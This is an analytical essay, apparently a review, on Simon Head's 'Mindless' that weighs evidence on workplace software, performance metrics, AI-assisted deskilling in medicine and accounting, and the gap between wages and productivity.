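Head traces the management of British universities to the Balanced Scorecard, which Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and the consultant David Norton set out in articles between 1992 and 1996. They argued that networked computers let a company track far more than its profits, and that managers should choose Key Performance Indicators (KPIs) in four areas: customers, internal processes, finance, and "innovation and learning". Head blames the fourth area for a "blizzard" of KPIs in universities, such as the value of a scholar's grants and the number of awards, known as "indicators of esteem". *Mindless* covers the same ground, but the details here come from Head's 2011 essay for The New York Review of Books.

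The Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) provided the most important of these numbers. Every six or seven years, departments submitted four pieces of work by each academic they selected. In 2008 they entered 52,409 academics and more than 200,000 books and articles. Sixty-seven panels, usually of ten to twenty specialists each, graded every piece from 1* to 4*, and departments with lower grades received less money. On those figures, each panellist had about 150 to 300 pieces to read, even if only one panellist read each piece.

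Departments passed the pressure on to individuals. In 2007 a friend of Head's at Oxford struggled to meet the deadline for a book that was a lifetime's project. About $120,000 of funding was thought to depend on it, and his "line manager", a fellow academic, made a couple of pointed phone calls. A young historian in London said that a line manager asked about a journal's influence and the number of citations, but hardly asked whether the article was any good. Richard Baggaley, European publishing director of Princeton University Press, thought the exercise discouraged scholars from writing "big idea books" and favoured safe articles they could finish on time.

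There is still a reasonable case for assessment. Nearly every British university depends on the state for research money, and the state has to divide it somehow. If it used reputation, a strong department at a new university would have little chance of catching up with Oxford. The RAE at least had specialists read the work, which relies more on practice, in Head's sense, than counting citations would. It also barely fits his three-part definition of a CBS, since people made the judgments and no expert system told them what to decide. Head's better objection is that the specialists had no time to judge properly. His evidence of damage is mostly testimony, which can't show whether British research as a whole got worse.

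The RAE has since become the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a name Head dismissed as "Orwellian newspeak". The REF has run twice, in 2014 and 2021, and also grades the "impact" of research outside universities, which Head had feared would give business too much influence. The 2014 round cost almost £250 million, according to a press report cited in *The "rough beast" that is the REF*, a review of a book about the exercise. The reviewer agrees with the book that the REF survives because it helps managers discipline academics, and accepts that metrics could produce broadly similar results for much less money. If the results would be that similar, expert reading adds less than its defenders hope.

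### A professor's profit and loss

In America, Head's essay argues, the pressure falls on teaching instead. In 2008–09 Texas A&M University gave each faculty member a profit-and-loss account. Chester Dunning, a tenured historian of Russia with a distinguished research record, came out like this:

$85,275 (teaching revenue) − $112,138 (salary and benefits) = −$26,863

The university therefore counted Dunning as a loss. The formula left out research, publications and grants, so a professor who stopped writing and taught one more large class would have scored better.

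It also favoured cheap staff. At the university's campus in Commerce, Texas, Stephanie Juarez, who did not have tenure, brought in $113,960 and cost $43,447. Tony Demars, who was on the path to tenure, brought in $98,838 and cost $82,969. That makes a surplus of $70,513 for Juarez and $15,869 for Demars, so she was more than four times as "profitable", mainly because the university paid her about half as much. (The essay gives her profit as $86,411, which doesn't match its other figures.)

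A university has good reason to find out whether its teaching covers its costs. The problem is calculating this for one person at a time and leaving out half of that person's job. Texas A&M later took the figures off its website, saying it was continuing "to refine the data".

### Doctors, protocols and a diagnostic machine

Less of the book's argument about medicine is publicly available. According to the Kirkus review, CBSs now control the complex work of physicians and help manage hospitals. In the excerpt published by Salon, Head writes that health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that also organise care, constantly press doctors to follow standard treatment protocols that the HMO's database shows to be faster and cheaper than the alternatives. He mentions these protocols in the same sentence as call-centre scripts.

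Head's 2003 book, *The New Ruthless Economy*, goes into more detail. According to *Working in the digital age*, it claims that seeing 30 patients a day became the norm for managed-care doctors in the 1990s. A doctor would describe a patient's symptoms by telephone to the organisation's medical director, who assigned them to a subgroup and said "what can and cannot be done". Head objected that medicine doesn't yield the unequivocal rules managers would need to build such controls.

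Managed care did hold insurance premiums and national health spending steady, as a share of the economy, for five or six years, according to the health economist Enthoven (1999) in *Managed Care*. But by then doctors and patients were so angry that he thought it was failing. A protocol can also draw on far more cases than any one doctor will see, an advantage that Head's comparison with a call-centre script rather obscures.

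Software has since become much better at the kind of judgment Head thought it could only imitate. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* pointed out that the cases were rare ones and that the physicians had no reference works or digital tools. Microsoft said the system was not yet ready for clinical use.

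Reference works might have narrowed the gap, but its size still weakens Head's assumption that an experienced professional will judge better than a machine. When doctors overrule such a system on difficult diagnoses, their patients will probably be worse off on average.

But the study compared diagnoses, and Head's complaint is also about what happens to the doctor. The study didn't test whether physicians who work with such a system for years keep their own skill, a question with its own evidence. A better diagnosis also doesn't settle whether the doctor or the system is in charge. An HMO could give MAI-DxO to its doctors as an adviser, or require them to accept its answer and see 40 patients a day. And a test on published case records leaves out explaining the diagnosis to a patient, or noticing that she has stopped taking her pills because she can't afford them.

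### The concierge economy

Rich people can often avoid all this in what Head calls a "concierge economy", where they pay for doctors, bankers and other professionals who know them personally. In a passage that Skidelsky quotes, Head says that information systems there "supplement rather than replace the skills of employees". Goldman's private bank, which doesn't use scripts, belongs to this economy, although Head describes the same company's mortgage business as a factory.

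Companies let employees use their judgment when the customer pays enough. That doesn't prove that judgment gives better results, since people would pay for a concierge doctor who offers long appointments and answers the phone even if the diagnoses were no more accurate. Given the Microsoft results, patients are probably best served by a doctor who consults the software and still has an hour to talk. The software doesn't limit that arrangement to the rich, but an hour of a doctor's time is expensive.

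## Whether the systems make workers less skilled and worse paid

Few people work in the concierge economy. For everyone else, Head thinks, losing the use of judgment eventually means losing pay. Near the start of the book, in a passage that *'Mindless' can be pretty depressing* quotes, he writes that companies use information technology to "deskill labor, diminish its role, and so weaken its earning power". He calls the widening gap between what workers produce and what they earn "the desired outcome". His argument needs four premises:

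1. CBSs take judgment out of jobs.
2. People who don't use their judgment lose it, or never gain it.
3. Less skilled workers have less power to bargain, so their pay lags behind their output.
4. Managers choose all this, and the technology doesn't force it on them.

### Deskilled jobs

The first premise belongs to an older debate. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer Harry Braverman argued that managers separate planning work from doing it so that they can hire cheaper workers and control them more closely. He was thinking mainly of Taylor's methods, and Head in effect extends the claim to networked software. The sociologist Paul Attewell attacked Braverman's thesis on theoretical and empirical grounds in "The Deskilling Controversy" (1987).

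A study of one call centre can show that its jobs need less judgment than they used to, but not that the average job does, because the same software creates work elsewhere for programmers and analysts. Sometimes an existing job comes to need more skill. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw found in 2007 that valve manufacturers required more skill from their machine operators when they adopted information technology. So the first premise holds for many of the jobs Head describes, but it is doubtful as a claim about work in general.

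It also doesn't cover the people in those jobs. Barker complains that Head "didn't prove that we're becoming dumber" and showed only that automation may be making work more degrading. The pickers at Allentown had a mindless job, but nothing in their accounts suggests that they had become less intelligent or couldn't have handled a better job if Amazon had offered one. The subtitle of *Mindless* depends on the second premise, and most of the direct evidence for and against it appeared after the book.

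### The accountants who forgot

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe people who did lose a skill at a Northern European accounting firm they call AccComp. In 2008 the firm adopted a program that calculated how much its clients' buildings, machines and cars lost in value each year, a task that the country's tax rules make notoriously complicated. The program filled in reports that looked just like the tax office's form, and the errors that had been frequent disappeared.

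Seven years later, AccComp dropped the program because managers wanted everyone on one standard system. The new system couldn't do these calculations, and the accountants found that they couldn't either. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. The accountants hadn't known that the old program made an adjustment, so nobody had made it. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's maker to correct the reports.

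The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. They concluded that relying on the program had made the accountants complacent, so they paid less attention to the task, forgot how to do it and relied on the program even more. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. "You could trust the software to do things right," said Sue, who had been at the firm for fifteen years and had once known the work well. Two younger colleagues, who arrived at about the same time as the program, never learned to handle the harder cases. These findings fit both halves of Head's premise.

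The case covers only one firm, and nobody tested the accountants' skill before the program arrived, but the faulty tax reports are better evidence than memories alone. The case supports Head less on motive, because his phrase "the desired outcome" doesn't fit AccComp. The head of the unit, who knew the work thoroughly, was surprised to learn that her accountants couldn't say where some of the numbers came from. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues therefore distinguish "skill erosion", which can happen without anyone wanting it, from deskilling in Braverman's sense, which is a deliberate strategy.

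### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after.

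That is a large drop for such experienced people in such a short time, which is a reason for caution. The later group of patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could matter a great deal. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also did not fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, and calls the study "a contested first signal".

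A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how many examinations led the doctors to find a polyp of at least 5 mm.

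| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The two studies may not contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had become less watchful, perhaps because they were used to having help, but they hadn't lost the ability to find adenomas. But the experienced Norwegians never benefited from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. *Augmentation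 or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October, still treats the loss of unassisted skill as an early signal from a single study, but it doesn't consider the Norwegian trial.

### Learning with a machine's help

The evidence that people fail to gain skills is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they lose them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several recent studies. Liu and colleagues found that people who had brief AI help with mathematics and reading then gave up sooner and did worse without it. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who had AI while learning an unfamiliar software library mastered less of it, though their experiment had only 52 participants, according to *Brainrot* (2026). Strömberg and colleagues estimated from 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students that those who adopted AI got better homework marks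 but did worse in closed-book exams.

How people use the help seems to matter more than how often they ask for it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked a simulated AI for help did worse once it was gone. But their later performance was more closely linked to how much they had reasoned for themselves while help was available than to how often they had asked for it. This fits Head's argument, since a picker whose device dictates every step has no chance to reason for herself. However, none of these studies shows that the effect lasts for years, and results from students may not apply to employees learning a job.

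In one large workplace study, people did learn from a machine. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024; published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) used data on 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business process software, which makes it an especially good test of Head's argument. The company gradually gave its agents an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested replies while they chatted with customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not gain significantly and did slightly worse on quality.

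The assistant sometimes broke down, which let the researchers see how agents performed without it. During these breakdowns, agents who had used it for about three months still handled chats faster than before they got it. The improvement was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely, and those who often ignored them showed none. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and a faster chat isn't necessarily a better one. Even so, this is the opposite of what Head's second premise implies. Agents can apparently learn by following instructions on a screen, if the instructions are good and the agents can see how the customer responds.

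The assistant's design probably mattered. Agents could edit or ignore its suggestions, and on average they adopted only 38% of them. The Toshiba agent in Head's story had no such freedom. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found less benefit. AI improved the agents' interaction with customers but did not resolve more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

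On the evidence so far, people can lose a skill after years of letting software do the whole task, and they learn less when it does their thinking for them. But working with an expert system doesn't by itself make them lose their judgment, though the second premise seems to require that it does.

### What happens to the pay

The support agents' gains also bear on the third premise. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. This is good for novices, but it makes an experienced agent who asks for a raise easier to replace. The company also trained the assistant on its best agents' conversations, so those agents helped make their own skill less scarce. In Head's terms, this is practice turning into process. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, so it is unknown whether this reduced anyone's pay.

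Head's basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $12 an hour (an invented wage) and her manager raises her target from 250 units an hour to 500, as Amazon's managers did at Allentown:

$12 ÷ 250 units = 4.8 cents a unit

$12 ÷ 500 units = 2.4 cents a unit

The company has halved its labour cost per unit. If it now raises her wage to $15, the labour for each unit costs 3 cents. She earns a quarter more for producing twice as much, and the company keeps most of the saving. Her pay would have to reach $24 to rise as much as her output.

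This calculation doesn't involve skill. The worker is no less skilled at 500 units an hour than at 250, and older colleagues who couldn't manage the new pace might say she is more skilled. Her pay stays at $12 because she can't make the company pay more. In the excerpt published by ZNetwork, Head gives a reason that has little to do with skill, which is that the pressure of the work keeps employees "off balance and thus ill placed to secure wage increases". For warehouse work, he could drop the second premise and reach the same conclusion.

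History also suggests that unskilled workers can do well. Skidelsky notes that Ford's assembly line allowed higher wages and shorter hours, although it took much of the skill out of making a car. After the Second World War, he adds, strong unions raised wages in line with productivity. By 2017, according to Head's essay in The New York Review of Books, only 6.5% of American private-sector workers belonged to a union. The decline of unions may therefore explain more about pay than the spread of CBSs does, although monitoring probably makes unions harder to organise.

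In the same essay, Head says that American workers' output has risen for at least thirty years while their real earnings have stagnated or fallen. Economists disagree about the size of this gap. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, calculated in 2015 that productivity had grown by about 72% since 1973 and the median worker's hourly compensation by about 9%. They blamed policies that had weakened workers' bargaining power. The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein argued in 2008 that pay had kept up with productivity if one counts benefits such as health insurance and adjusts pay and output for inflation with the same price index.

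Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different workers. Feldstein used average compensation, which includes executives and surgeons, while Bivens and Mishel used the median. If the average kept up and the median didn't, much of the missing money went to better-paid employees. That is an injustice if the people in the middle earned it, but it differs somewhat from the shift from wages to profits that Head describes.

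Economists also dispute why pay has lagged behind productivity. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found in 2018 that when American productivity grew one percentage point faster, median compensation grew 0.7 to 1 point faster. They concluded that productivity still raises pay but other forces have been holding pay down. Workplace software could be one of those forces, along with weaker unions and foreign competition. National figures can't separate their effects, and Head's cases come from too few employers to do so.

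### The quarrel with Brynjolfsson and McAfee

Head's essay names Erik Brynjolfsson as an opponent of the fourth premise. Brynjolfsson, who later led the study of support agents, wrote *The Second Machine Age* (2014) and *Machine, Platform, Crowd* (2017) with Andrew McAfee, then his colleague at MIT. Head calls them "propagandists" for corporate managers. He says their books refer to Amazon eighteen times, always to praise a technical breakthrough such as its recommendation engine, without mentioning how it monitors its staff. He also found no references to labour unions in the books.

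Head mainly accuses Brynjolfsson and McAfee of determinism. They write that we need "to let the technologies of the second machine age do their work" and then deal with the challenges. Head thinks this excuses the managers, because if the technology makes layoffs and low pay inevitable, nobody decided on them, and the state has to look after the workers who are harmed.

This is not entirely fair. Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit that technical progress can leave some people, "even a majority of them", worse off, which a propagandist would probably have left out. They want governments to improve education and support low earners, and *The Second Machine Age* ends by saying that technology is not destiny. But they more or less take for granted how companies use the technology. Their remedies come afterwards, through schools and taxes, whereas Head wants to change what happens at work. He is right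 that they pass over this, and the later study of support agents helps his case, since working with an assistant that agents may ignore is different from following a compulsory script.

### Germany and other models

If managers have a real choice, the same technology should produce different jobs in different places. Head's best evidence for this comes from Virginia Doellgast of Cornell, who studied call centres in the German telecommunications industry. Under Germany's system of codetermination, employees have a legal right, through elected works councils, to a say in how their employer uses monitoring technology. Doellgast found that employees had negotiated limits on real-time tracking of their performance and on the use of that tracking to set their pace. Many worked in self-managing teams, had no script, and could influence how they talked to customers.

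According to Head, these call centres had less stress, lower turnover, higher pay and better service than both American call centres and German ones without employee representation. The comparison within Germany is more persuasive because both groups worked under the same national laws and training system. It still doesn't prove that representation caused the difference, as companies with works councils may have been richer or had more demanding customers to begin with.

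When the service workers' union Ver.di asked Amazon for talks on pay and conditions at Leipzig in December 2012, management refused, saying employees should be "thinking about their customers". Two months later, German television reported that security guards with alleged neo-Nazi connections had intimidated temporary workers in a company dormitory near Bad Hersfeld. The federal labour minister criticised Amazon, and the company's local chief executive said he would welcome more works councils. Head thought Ver.di had a good chance of organising Amazon's entire German workforce.

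But a legal right to be consulted evidently doesn't guarantee a tolerable pace. The overseers who questioned packers about their bathroom visits were in Augsburg, also in Germany, and European parliamentarians who visited Amazon's German warehouses in October 2026 heard that targets keep rising.

Head openly acknowledges that if the union succeeded, productivity would grow more slowly, and customers would pay more and could no longer count on next-day delivery. He expects customers to lose far more in monetary terms than employees would gain, but asks whether such inconvenience matters much beside "millions of lives damaged". His argument fits poorly with the example of the call centres, where treating employees well also improved the service. The difference may be that discretion is more useful in talking to a customer than in fetching an item from a shelf.

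Skidelsky lists Head's other models, which include workplaces in Norway and Denmark where employees help design the software they will use. If the boiler company had done this, its technicians could have asked for a step that let them look behind the plaster. The Mondragon cooperatives in the Basque region of Spain belong to their workers, and a trust owns Britain's John Lewis Partnership for the benefit of its staff. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, is known for paying its factory workers by the piece. At a fixed 4.8 cents a unit, the warehouse worker who went from 250 units an hour to 500 would earn $24 an hour instead of $12. This would address Head's complaint about pay but not his complaint about skill, because piecework gives her no more room to use her own judgment.

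These examples show that managers have choices, but they are weaker evidence that most companies could make the same ones. Skidelsky observes that such practices have become rare.

### A coalition or a shorter week

In his last chapter, Head proposes a political remedy. He calls for a "dominant coalition" of Americans who are losing out: poorly paid workers of all races at companies like Walmart and Amazon, middle managers whose real incomes have shrunk, and professionals outside the concierge economy. He expects public debate to open up as more people see that the economy fails most of them.

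They would make uneasy allies. Middle managers suffer from the systems but also enforce the targets. Many of these potential allies are also Amazon customers, who would have to pay more for their parcels. Head needs them to vote as employees, though he says companies constantly appeal to them as customers.

Skidelsky thinks Head badly underestimates how far business culture would have to change to preserve worthwhile jobs for the majority. He also finds the book nostalgic, "a lament for a vanished world" of the 1950s and 1960s, before digital controls. He remembers that world in Britain as one of incompetent gentlemen, shoddy goods and dreadful food, though with something "undeniably 'human'" about it. The charge of nostalgia is only partly fair, because the examples Head holds up as models were all operating when he wrote, and his own history of Taylor and Ford shows how little judgment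 many factory jobs allowed well before the computer. But wages did rise with output in the post-war decades, and it is reasonable to miss that.

Skidelsky would rather give up on saving the jobs. In a 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, Keynes predicted that machines would replace more and more labour and that the challenge would be to turn the resulting unemployment into leisure. Skidelsky draws the same lesson from *Mindless*, though Head did not intend it, and argues that people should work less, consume less and have more free time.

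This would spare the warehouse worker some of her mindless hours, but she would still need the money. At 500 units an hour, she can do her old week's work in half the time. To keep the same pay for half the hours, she would need to earn $24 an hour. Head wants her to get that raise, but she has no power to get it herself.
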